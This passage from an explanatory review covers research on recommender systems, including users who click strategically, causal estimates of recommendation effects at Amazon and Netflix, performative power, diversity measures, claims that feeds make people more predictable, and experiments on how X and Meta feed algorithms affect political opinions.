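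Other parts of a recommender can also distort shorter experiments by adapting to the change being tested. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) compares six ways of introducing newer or less familiar music on YouTube Music's homepage. It warns that the components that gather, filter and rank songs all respond to a change in what people hear. These responses can amplify or cancel the intended effect.

### People who click with the algorithm in mind

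Many viewers know that the software learns from how they respond to videos, and some change their behaviour as a result.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Ana would get 3 units of enjoyment from a cat video now and 2 from whatever replaces it if she skips. She believes that watching it will fill her next ten recommendations with cat videos, which she would enjoy at only 1 unit each because she would soon tire of them. If she skips it, she expects ten videos from her usual mix, at 2 units each. Watching would therefore give her 3 + 10 = 13 units and skipping 2 + 20 = 22, so she skips a video she would like, which leaves false evidence in the log that she dislikes cat videos.

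Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, whatever people did. Only the instructions differed between groups, so differences in behaviour could not come from better or worse recommendations.

Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told the rest neither. People in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second. The third group fell about halfway between, which suggests that people already assume the algorithm takes likes into account.

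Cen and colleagues also varied whether people expected to benefit from what the algorithm learned. They told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Those who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped three more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seemed to be giving up some immediate enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster, much as the long-horizon systems described earlier give up some immediate clicks to get more later.

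Participants may have changed their behaviour partly to do what the researchers wanted. Someone told that likes matter might press the button more often to be helpful. Cen and colleagues respond that people who were told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions did not mention those buttons. People who expected recommendations also used controls that no instruction mentioned, such as pausing and jumping within a song, more often. Still, the promise of personal recommendations may have made people more interested in the task as well as more strategic.

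When the researchers asked about real platforms, some participants described elaborate tactics. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping for more punk. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that similar songs would not take over their feeds. Some browsed privately or kept several YouTube accounts. About 47% of participants described behaviour of this kind, but the figure is very rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions, and the share varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

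Users may also try to change what other people see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared videos partly to counter what they saw as the suppression of marginalised groups.

This makes engagement data harder to interpret. People may like a video because they enjoyed it or because they want recommendations closer to it, and they may skip a video they enjoyed because they don't want ten more. In an example from Cen and colleagues, a company tests a new algorithm and sees more likes. People might like the new recommendations less and be pressing the button more often to steer the algorithm elsewhere, but the company would normally conclude that they prefer the new algorithm.

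In performative prediction terms, people's behaviour depends on what they believe about a model as well as on the model itself. A company can therefore change its training data by explaining how its system works. In the weights X has published, a predicted copied link counts forty times as much as a predicted like. A user who learns this might start copying links to posts they want more of, and the model would have to adjust because a copied link would no longer mean the same thing.

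A platform could instead ask people what they want. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system on Instagram that lets people add and suppress interests directly. They can add an interest without any earlier related activity, so Ana could ask for chess even if her feed had never shown her a chess video. In one randomised test, engineers replaced a fixed limit on how old videos for these requests could be with a more flexible rule. The share of active interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds rose by 8.34% over seven days. People's responses to those videos still go into their ordinary histories and the next round of training.

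## How much do recommendations change what people consume?

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, which came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. This figure measures where people found what they watched, not what they would have watched if the homepage had shown them something else. Someone who opens Netflix to watch a particular film and clicks on it at the top of the homepage counts towards the 80%, even if she would otherwise have searched for it.

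Guo and colleagues (2026), who work at the company, similarly argue in *Beyond Raw Engagement* that views and clicks combine the effects of a title's quality, the model's behaviour, the title's position on the screen and the number of people it reached. To separate these effects, they propose estimating what people would have watched without a particular title or change to the model.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

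About 30% of visits to Amazon product pages came through recommendations in 2013–14. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) examines how many of these visits the recommendations caused. Someone looking at winter gloves may click on a recommended hat, but people who need gloves often need a hat too, and many would have searched for one without the recommendation.

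The study used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their histories. The web addresses showed whether each person reached a product through a recommendation or in some other way.

The researchers looked for days when visits to one product suddenly rose at least fivefold while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed almost constant. A television appearance might send people to an author's new book, for example. If people also started searching for the author's older books, the researchers rejected the case, because interest in both had risen. Otherwise, they attributed the extra clicks on recommendations to the recommendations themselves:

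causal click rate = extra recommendation clicks ÷ extra visits to the product

As a made-up example, suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits a day, 12 of which lead to a click on a recommended book. A television appearance then brings 1,000 extra visits and 30 extra clicks, so the causal click rate is 3%. At that rate, recommendations cause at most 3 of the usual 12 clicks, and at least 9 of the 12 people would have found the recommended book anyway.

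Across more than 4,000 real surges, the causal click rate was also about 3%. Sharma and colleagues concluded that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway. Their estimate assumes that people who arrive during a surge respond to recommendations as other visitors do. If people who come for one book they saw on television browse less than regular customers, the rate for regular customers is higher, and recommendations may cause more than a quarter of their clicks.

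An experiment that Sharma and colleagues cite suggests that the estimate is about right. A Latin American shopping site randomly turned recommendations on or off for 600,000 users, and the recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. If recommendations bring in 30% of Amazon's page views and cause a quarter of those, they cause 7.5% of all views, so Amazon gets about 8% more views than it would without them.

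### What Netflix would lose with a simpler recommender

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much less people would watch if Netflix chose its recommendations in simpler ways. They treat each person's day as a choice between about 7,000 titles and watching nothing. In their model,

appeal of a title = match with the person's current tastes + bonus if recommended + chance

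A neural network estimates a person's tastes from their viewing history. A title's appeal also includes a bonus that depends on the title and its position on the homepage. The more appealing a title is compared with the alternatives, the more likely the person is to watch it.

The researchers fitted this model to 35 days of viewing by about two million people in the United States. Netflix recommends titles to people who probably like them already, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the bonus. The researchers instead compared people with similar histories who saw different recommendations. These recommendations differed partly because Netflix shows some titles at random to learn how people respond. The researchers checked the model with an experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions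 of how viewing would move between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

They then simulated three replacements for the current recommender. The chance that a person watches anything on a given day would fall by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% if everyone saw the same list of the most popular titles, and by 4% with matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier. Matrix factorisation matches people with titles much as X finds candidate posts, by multiplying lists of numbers.

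These losses are far smaller than 80%, because people could still search, or find something to watch among the simpler recommendations. The simulation had no version without recommendations. It also assumed that people would trust random suggestions as much as they trust the current ones, so Zielnicki and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, think the true losses would probably be larger. But they used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which may exaggerate how much Netflix's recommendations have improved since.

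The simulated losses measure only whether people watch something, but recommendations can also change which title they watch. Zielnicki and colleagues find that recommending a typical title to an average person roughly triples the chance that they watch it. Suppose it raises this chance from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The people who actually get the recommendation from Netflix like the title much more than average. For them, the study's breakdown implies that about 16 in 1,000 would watch it without the recommendation and 30 in 1,000 with it, so the recommendation causes nearly half of the viewing. Some of these people would otherwise have watched something else, so the effect on one title is much larger than the effect on total viewing.

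Aridor and colleagues measured how improvements to Netflix's recommender changed viewing, in an experiment covering 8.56 million people. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix gave one randomly chosen group of subscribers a frozen version of the recommender and another group every improvement its engineers released. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched anything by 0.21%.

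If improvements kept adding 0.21% every two months, they would add about 13% over ten years, roughly three times Netflix's estimated gain over matrix factorisation in the simulation. The difference may arise because the gains from separate improvements overlap, these two months were unusually productive, or the simulation underestimates the total.

### Measuring how far a firm can move people

These studies estimate what recommenders do now. A regulator may also want to know how much a company could change people's behaviour if it chose to. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this:

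P = max over f of (1/N) × Σ E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here f is a change the firm could make to its algorithm, u is one of its N users, z(u) is what that user does now, and z_f(u) is what the user would do after the change. E averages over chance, and Σ adds the results for all users. Performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm.

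Suppose a feed has two users, Ana and Ben, and one possible change to its ranking. The change would make Ana watch six more minutes of chess a day and Ben two fewer. The average distance is (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4 minutes, so the feed's performative power over chess viewing is 4. Total chess viewing would rise by four minutes, or two per person, because the changes partly cancel. If a second possible change would shift each person's viewing by five minutes, the feed's performative power would be 5, the larger of the two averages.

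An investigator has to choose which users, which changes and which behaviour to study. For a video site, the behaviour could be how long people watch extreme content, or what kinds of video creators make. A firm's power is the largest effect it could have, so the effect of any one change gives a minimum for that power. In an earlier study of search advertising, moving an advertisement from the second position to the first produced 0.0048 extra clicks each time it appeared, about 21% more than the average for the second position. Hardt and colleagues show that the search firm's power over clicks is at least 0.0048, provided that one person's advertisements don't affect what others click on.

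Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm's performative power limits how much accuracy it can gain by steering people instead of just fitting its model to existing data. In their simplified market, personalisation increases a firm's power, while competition between two firms with interchangeable services reduces it to zero. They distinguish power from harm because a firm may never use its power, and some large changes in behaviour are good for people.

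### Moving the top search result

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring Google's own price-comparison service in search results. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the performative power of Google's search ranking without the company's help, using a browser extension that rearranged results to test how much their order matters.

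Each time a participant searched on Google, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it chose an arrangement at random. Sometimes it left the page unchanged, and sometimes it swapped two of the top three results or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. Over five months, 85 people contributed about 45,600 usable clicks, almost all on Google.

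Google's first result received 43% of clicks when it stayed in place and 24% when the extension moved it down one position, a loss of about 44%. Moving it down two positions reduced its share by 27 percentage points, or more than half. Advertisements and shopping boxes reduced its clicks further. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, advertisements, boxes and a drop of one position together reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

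In every arrangement, the top result received the most clicks on average. A company that learned only from clicks could therefore conclude that whichever of these rankings it used was correct, much as the stable models described earlier fit the data they produce. But Google's original first result got more clicks in the top position than its original second or third result did when moved there, so the results themselves also affected what people clicked.

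The 85 participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, and such a small group cannot represent everyone who uses Google. But the Commission had found a loss of similar size for a drop of two positions in the United Kingdom, which makes the result more credible.

The experiment measured single clicks. Since the extension chose a new arrangement for each new search, people had little chance to learn that the top result had become less reliable. If Google permanently put worse results first, people might scroll further or use another search engine, and the effect of position could shrink. The extension also changed where people clicked after they had decided to search, which is easier to influence than whether someone watches anything on Netflix that day.

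### When ordinary records are enough

Outside investigators usually cannot run experiments like these on a feed. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, worked out when they could use ordinary records instead. They define the steerability of consumption as the difference that a change in recommendations makes to what people consume in the next period:

steerability = average consumption after recommendations B − average consumption after recommendations A

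If a platform always recommends chess to chess fans, researchers can't use its records to compare fans who got those recommendations with fans who didn't.

Unexpected events can fill this gap. Suppose Ana and Ben both watch an hour of chess this week, but last week news of a championship led Ana to watch much more chess than Ben. Because the platform changes its recommendations gradually, it still shows Ana more chess. If many pairs like this differ in what they watch next week, the recommendations are a likely cause.

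The comparison works only if viewing changes unpredictably in both weeks and the platform responds to what people watch. Last week's change gives Ana and Ben different recommendations, and this week's brings their viewing to the same level. Cheng and colleagues prove that two such changes in a row are enough to identify steerability from records of a single step, and that one change is not enough. In a simpler, linear version of the model, a longer record can make up for a missing change.

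The method also assumes that last week's viewing affects next week's only through what happens in between. If the championship gave Ana a lasting chess habit, she might watch more next week even without the extra recommendations, and the investigator would wrongly attribute the difference to the recommendations. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding long-term habits to the description of each person's current state, but this works only if the investigator has measured those habits.

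Adjusting for more history creates another problem, because fewer people share the same history. Cheng and colleagues show this with American avocado sales, treating the price as the seller's action. When they adjusted for sales in one earlier period, they found both high and low prices after every level of past sales. When they adjusted for nine periods, about a quarter of the data had sales histories with no high-price case to compare against. They did not test the method on records from a recommender system.

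### Three kinds of variety

Recommendations may have different effects on the variety of what one person consumes, the similarity between what different people consume, and the share of all consumption that goes to popular items. In this invented example, four people each divide their time equally among the items they watch.

| What each person watches | Items per person | Overlap between two people | Concentration |
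|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own favourite | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All four people's favourites | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Their own favourite and one shared hit | 2 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Their own favourite and a different new item | 2 | 0 | 0.13 |

Overlap between two people is the number of items both watch divided by the number at least one watches. Concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each item's share of total viewing. It is 1 if everyone watches the same single item.

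If a recommender persuades four people to watch the same hit as well as their usual favourites, each person's viewing becomes more varied, but the group's viewing becomes more concentrated. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. If the recommender instead introduces each person to a different new item, individual variety rises by the same amount and the group's viewing becomes less concentrated.

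In 2020, David Holtz and colleagues reported a field experiment with podcast recommendations on Spotify. Aridor and colleagues cite it as evidence that personalised recommendations spread consumption across more products, while *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that recommendations reduce the variety of what people listen to. Both can be true, because if people stop watching the shared hit in the table and return to their own favourites, each person watches fewer different items and the group's viewing is less concentrated.

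### Concentration compared with what?

Recommenders often favour popular items because they have more data about them. When Netflix has little evidence that someone would like an obscure film, recommending a hit is safer. Aridor and colleagues argue that better algorithms can learn more from the same data, which mostly helps moderately popular titles. Netflix can already predict who will like the biggest hits, and it has too little data about the most obscure titles for a better algorithm to help much.

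The results of their experiment fit this explanation. Two months of improvements reduced the concentration of recommendations by 5.7% and the concentration of viewing by 1.2%. Recommendations and viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles mainly to others in the top half. The number of different titles each person watched rose by 1.2%. Viewing changed less than recommendations, probably because people also searched for titles and continued shows they had already started.

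Whether a recommender appears to concentrate viewing or spread it out depends on what it is compared with, as well as on the measure used. In the simulations by Zielnicki and colleagues, replacing the current recommender with a list of the most popular titles would raise the concentration of viewing by 42.5%, and going back to matrix factorisation would raise it by 37.5%. Random recommendations would lower it by 2.5%.

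Two measures of concentration can also give different results. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index depends mainly on the biggest hits, while the Gini coefficient measures how unequally viewing is spread across all titles, including the thousands that few people watch. The Gini coefficient would fall by 0.1% with the popularity chart.

### Does variety fall as the system retrains?

Netflix's experiment lasted two months, and its frozen version did not show what happens without recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated a longer period, starting from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm.

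In the simulation, each person sometimes chooses from 20 recommended items and otherwise from a mixture of popular items, items they have often chosen before and unfamiliar ones. The researchers varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. They tested eight recommenders and retrained each one monthly for 24 months on people's choices.

The researchers measured individual variety by how evenly each person's choices were spread over the items that person had consumed. At the end of the two years, simulated Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often had more varied histories. On Amazon the differences were small and depended on the recommender. But individual variety fell steadily over time in each group, however often its members used the recommendations. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain in individual variety is illusory, because the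 feedback loop reduces variety over time.

However, variety also fell among simulated people who never followed a recommendation, and the recommender cannot have caused the decline in that group. One likely cause is the rule for unaided choices, which takes 40% of the candidates from items the person has already chosen most often. To isolate the effect of recommendations, we should compare people who follow them with people who don't at the same date. In the Last.fm simulation, individual variety was higher among those who followed them.

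The measure can also fall when nobody's tastes have narrowed. If Ana buys one chess book and one frying pan, her purchases are perfectly even. If she then buys coffee every week for a year, they become very uneven, although she has added a third item. The measure can also rise without people discovering much that is new to them, as it did when Last.fm users with one recommender spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

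Four months earlier, the same research group had reached a different conclusion using Amazon data. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the loop broadens what individuals buy while concentrating total demand on a few products. In the 2026 paper, the researchers attribute this paradox largely to comparing, at a single date, people who follow recommendations to different degrees. Such comparisons cannot show how variety changes over time, but they better show what the recommendations caused.

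The effect of recommendations on similarity and concentration depended strongly on the setting. On Amazon, the Gini coefficient of total purchases was 0.71 when simulated shoppers never followed one of the recommenders and 0.95 when they always did. With three of the eight recommenders, the average overlap between customers more than doubled. On Last.fm, overlap rose by at most about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced it. Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that catalogue size explains much of this difference. The shoppers chose among 1,448 items and the listeners among 9,254 artists, so two listeners had less in common to begin with and recommendations were less likely to lead them to the same artist.

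## Do recommender systems make people more predictable?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks change people's preferences to make them more predictable. A feed can get clicks by showing people what they already like, but it can get more if their tastes become so predictable that it can always show them something they will click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and blames these algorithms for, among other things, the resurgence of fascism.

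Shoshana Zuboff, in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, reaches a similar conclusion from how technology companies make money. Google, Facebook and others sell advertisers predictions of what people will do. They first improved these predictions by collecting more data, then more varied data, and eventually found that "the surest way to predict behavior is to intervene at its source". Zuboff calls the pressure to make ever more certain predictions the prediction imperative.

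In Russell's account, software learns to change people because its training rewards it for doing so, even if no engineer intends this. Zuboff describes companies shaping behaviour deliberately, which they could do even if no algorithm had learned to. Her examples include the mobile game Pokémon Go, which led players to shops and restaurants that had paid for visitors, and the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who said that technology could make people, even if only 5% of them, do things they otherwise wouldn't. Both involve steering particular actions. This can make it more certain that a player will visit a café this afternoon without making it easier to predict what the player will do next month.

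### Would changing people be worth it?

Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns a platform nothing, so Russell's argument applies only to changes that make people both easier to predict and more likely to click.

In an invented example, Ana is in the mood for one of five subjects each evening, and her feed cannot detect which. She clicks on a video about that subject with probability 0.6 and on any other with probability 0.1. If the feed picks a subject at random, her chance of clicking is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. If her taste narrowed to chess alone, the feed would always pick the right subject and her chance of clicking would rise to 0.6.

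Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would exploit gains like this, but doubts that existing systems do. Making people more predictable is hard, so noise and the larger gain from serving their current tastes may swamp any benefit to the system.

Matching a user's present tastes does not always get the most clicks, because a small change in taste can raise the chance of a click on many later videos. If a video that narrows Ana's taste loses 0.1 expected clicks tonight but raises her chance of clicking on every later video by 0.001, later clicks make up the loss after 100 videos. The typical user in Luo and colleagues' bedtime study received about 400 videos a day.

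Noise is a bigger obstacle. For a rise from 0.2 to 0.201 to be twice its standard error, researchers would need at least 1.3 million later recommendations in each of two randomly assigned groups. A large platform has that much data, but its ordinary logs are not randomised, and each click follows thousands of other recommendations that might have caused it. The system would also need to be rewarded for later clicks, as were the simulated systems that learned to shift preferences. A reply to Freitas-Groff's post pointed out that Facebook had tested reinforcement learning for its notifications, which might involve some planning ahead, but it was unclear whether an algorithm that didn't plan ahead would have done just as well.

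Freitas-Groff also distinguishes new information from a new preference. If a feed introduces Ana to a chess channel, she may predictably click on its next ten videos because she now knows it exists, even though her preferences haven't changed. A field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota, supports this distinction. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports that recommendations changed how good members expected films to be, led them to look up more information, and made them watch more of the recommended films than exposure alone would explain.

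### How predictable people are now

MovieLens has been making recommendations since 1997, but its members still predict their own ratings better than it does. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used a prompt on the site's homepage to ask members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. Members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's predictions and 0.54–0.59 for newer recommenders that the researchers trained. Between two films from a member's top hundred recommendations, MovieLens correctly predicted which one the member would rate higher only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

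People ignored 98.8% of the prompts, so those who answered may be unusual. The newer recommenders were also about as good as people at ranking a member's films, and as good or better on old films with many ratings.

TikTok relies more on what people do than on ratings. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.65 million videos from viewing histories that users had donated. It found that a few topics made up much of each day's viewing, but those topics changed often. The researchers' software predicted with 70% accuracy whether someone would watch more than a tenth of a video. TikTok has more data and may predict this better.

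These results show that people remain far from fully predictable, but they cannot show whether the same people would have been harder to predict without recommendations.

### Barrier-to-Exit

Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, proposed a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. It is meant to capture how much effort people must make before a recommender recognises that their tastes have changed. It starts with a person's revealed preference for a category in each period:

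revealed preference = sum of (item's relevance to the category × person's rating)

If Ana gives two chess books 5 and 4 stars, and gives 4 stars to a biography that is half about chess, her revealed preference for chess is 5 + 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 11.

Next come two thresholds, set two standard deviations above and below the average of the person's recent revealed preferences and then averaged across categories. A person has left a category when their revealed preference goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one:

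Barrier-to-Exit = sum of the revealed preferences between those two points

In this invented example, the thresholds stay at 10 and 2.

| Reader | Revealed preference for chess, by quarter | Barrier-to-Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 11, 8, 6, 3, 1 | 8 + 6 + 3 = 17 |
| Ben | 11, 6, 1 | 6 |
| Carla | 11, 1 | None, because there is nothing in between |
| Dev | 11, 8, 8, 8, 8 | None, because he never leaves |

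Ana's score is higher than Ben's because she gave up chess books more slowly. Her recommendations may have kept drawing her back, or she may simply have lost interest gradually. The formula cannot distinguish these explanations because it leaves out what the system recommended. Rakova and Chowdhury had no access to MovieLens's recommendation lists and illustrated the measure with one member's ratings. They acknowledge that measuring the effect fully would require knowing what would have happened under other conditions, and that scores are hard to generalise across users.

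### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse*, Rystrøm (2023) nevertheless applied the measure to a commercial platform, using 51 million Amazon book ratings from about 15 million people between 1998 and 2018. If Zuboff is right, leaving a category should have become harder as Amazon's recommender improved.

Only 50,626 people qualified, by giving more than 20 ratings and leaving a category in the required way. Rystrøm puts this at about 0.1% of the total, but it is closer to 0.3% of 15 million. Barrier-to-Exit rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades, after adjusting for how many ratings people gave while leaving a category and for lasting differences between people and between categories.

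The trend is statistically clear, but its cause is unclear. Ratings are a poor substitute for records of what Amazon showed people. Customers write reviews partly to help other shoppers, while the recommender probably learns mainly from browsing and purchases. Even clicks can misrepresent what people were shown. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) found that the mix of news people clicked on still differed from the mix a recommender had shown them after adjusting for how many more articles were shown than clicked.

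The study also has no comparison group. Amazon's customers, catalogue and reviewing habits all changed between 1998 and 2018, and readers who never saw a recommendation might have shown the same trend. The early years have few observations, which makes a long-term trend harder to estimate.

If Amazon's recommendations had kept someone reading chess books for ever, that person would have no score, like Dev, because the average counts only people who changed. A recommender that trapped more people completely could therefore leave the average unchanged or even lower it. Rystrøm accepts that the results are not a "smoking gun" for manipulation and apply only to this small, very active group. They are also only indirect evidence about predictability, since Rystrøm measured how gradually people's ratings changed, not how accurately anyone could predict them.

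### Before and after Goodreads added recommendations

The book site Goodreads offers a more direct test, because for several years its recommendations came from other users, and it introduced algorithmic ones only in 2011. Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025), in *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, analysed the activity of about 876,000 users between 2007 and 2017. They repeatedly trained the same standard algorithms on two years of data and tested them on the following two months. If Goodreads's recommendations had made readers more predictable, these algorithms should have become more accurate after 2011.

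The researchers found no clear evidence of this. They did find that the variety of genres each person read in a month declined gradually after 2012. They measured variety by Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ (share of a genre × natural logarithm of that share)

Someone who divides their reading equally between two genres has an entropy of 0.69, and someone who spends 90% of it on one has an entropy of 0.33. Always guessing the favourite genre would be right half the time for the first reader and nine times out of ten for the second.

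The decline began after Goodreads introduced its recommender, but the site's users and catalogue were also growing, and Vaez Barenji and colleagues could not establish the cause. The lack of a clear change in accuracy is only weak evidence against Russell and Zuboff, because recommendations are much less prominent on Goodreads than on most feeds.

### People may narrow their choices anyway

A decline in variety over time may have causes other than recommendations. *Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, 2014) tracked how similar the films each MovieLens member rated were to one another. The researchers discarded each person's first 15 ratings and those from the next three months, because people may have been rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared the first blocks with the last.

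Both the recommendations and the films people rated became narrower over time. But the films narrowed less for people who had followed recommendations in at least half of their blocks than for people who had never followed any. Nguyen concludes that narrowing is a natural part of developing tastes, and that recommendations can slow it. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* reproduces this pattern in a simulation. The simulated people choose increasingly similar items even without recommendations, and recommendations make each person's choices more varied.

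The MovieLens members chose whether to follow recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start. People who like trying new things might follow more recommendations and also keep more varied tastes. Rakova and Chowdhury criticise the study for leaving out everyone who followed recommendations only some of the time. Still, Nguyen's results show why a study like Rystrøm's needs a comparison group.

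### The closest experiment so far

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, avoided self-selection with a randomised experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, each subscriber's home screen included a row of ten recommended podcasts. One group saw podcasts that a neural network chose based on their music history, and the other saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

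Personalisation increased the number of podcasts played per person by 28.9%. Among people who played any, the entropy of podcast categories, a measure of variety, was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. Personalisation could have caused part of this difference by persuading more people to try podcasts, since these newcomers played only about 1.5 each, too few for much variety. But when Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, the reduction was almost the same, at 11.3%.

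Personalisation also made listeners' choices 6% more different from one another. This probably makes someone's past listening a better guide to which category they will choose next, and the average listener's choices a worse one. If the same happens elsewhere, personalisation makes data about individuals more valuable for prediction, which fits Zuboff's account of what companies want.

It is less clear whether people's tastes had changed. Entropy was also 3.3% lower for podcasts that people found elsewhere in the app, where the experiment had not changed the recommendations. But this comparison includes only people who chose to listen there, and personalisation may have affected who did. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the two weeks ended.

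### An experiment that would answer the question

To test Russell's claim, a platform could randomly assign new users to one of three feeds for six months: one trained on clicks, one trained on how people later rate what they watched, and one that chooses videos at random. Before and after the six months, everyone would choose videos from the same lists, shown in random order and without recommendations. Researchers would measure how accurately they could predict these choices.

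Researchers would have to train the predictor only on choices from the neutral lists, using the same number of choices from each person. If they used the feeds' own logs, one group might seem more predictable only because its feed had collected more useful data.

Suppose the predictor is right 40% of the time in every group at the start. After six months, it is right 46% of the time for people with the click-trained feed and 43% for those with the random one. The click-trained feed has made people more predictable by three percentage points. The other three points of the increase would have happened anyway, perhaps because of the natural narrowing that Nguyen describes. If the predictor is also right 46% of the time for people whose feed was trained on ratings, the cause may be personalisation in general rather than training on clicks.

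To show whether the feed changed people's tastes or only what they knew about, the lists would need to include videos from channels that nobody in the experiment had seen, described the same way to everyone. If people became more predictable only when choosing among channels their feed had shown them, they may have learned about those channels without their tastes changing. A test of Zuboff's claim would also have to cover the behaviour that advertisers pay for, such as purchases and shop visits.

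The result could depend on which algorithm makes the predictions, so researchers might add a measure that does not rely on a single one. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) uses entropy to estimate how predictable people's choices are. People who chose more obscure items tended to be less predictable. A feed that introduced users to obscure videos might therefore make them harder to predict while still getting more clicks.

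Many people would probably abandon the random feed, so the researchers would have to pay everyone to take the final test, including people who had stopped using the app months earlier.

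## Do feeds change political opinions, and does switching them off change them back?

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used surveys to test whether the algorithm changes people's political opinions. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers recruited active users in the United States, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks that summer. The results cover the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% of whom said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

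Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 1,206 had been using the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once. One compared chronological-feed users who switched to the algorithm with those who didn't, and the other compared algorithmic-feed users who switched it off with those who kept it.

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), on an index of all the questions about policy priorities and current events. That is roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 55th. Switching it off changed the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Neither switch affected which party people supported or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly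 they feel towards their own party and the other one.

The figures for individual questions show the same pattern.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
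| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks with the algorithm, people who had started with the chronological feed held views close to those of people who had used the algorithm all along. We would expect this if the algorithm had changed the long-term users' views before the experiment began, though the two groups may have differed for other reasons.

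An earlier experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to study more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform during the 2020 US election. They gave a randomly chosen group chronological feeds for three months. These people spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

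Meta promoted this result as evidence that its algorithms do not harm democracy by polarising people, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study*. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the result does not show this. If an algorithm changes people's views and the change lasts, an experiment that switches the algorithm off will show no effect.

### Accounts that stay in the feed

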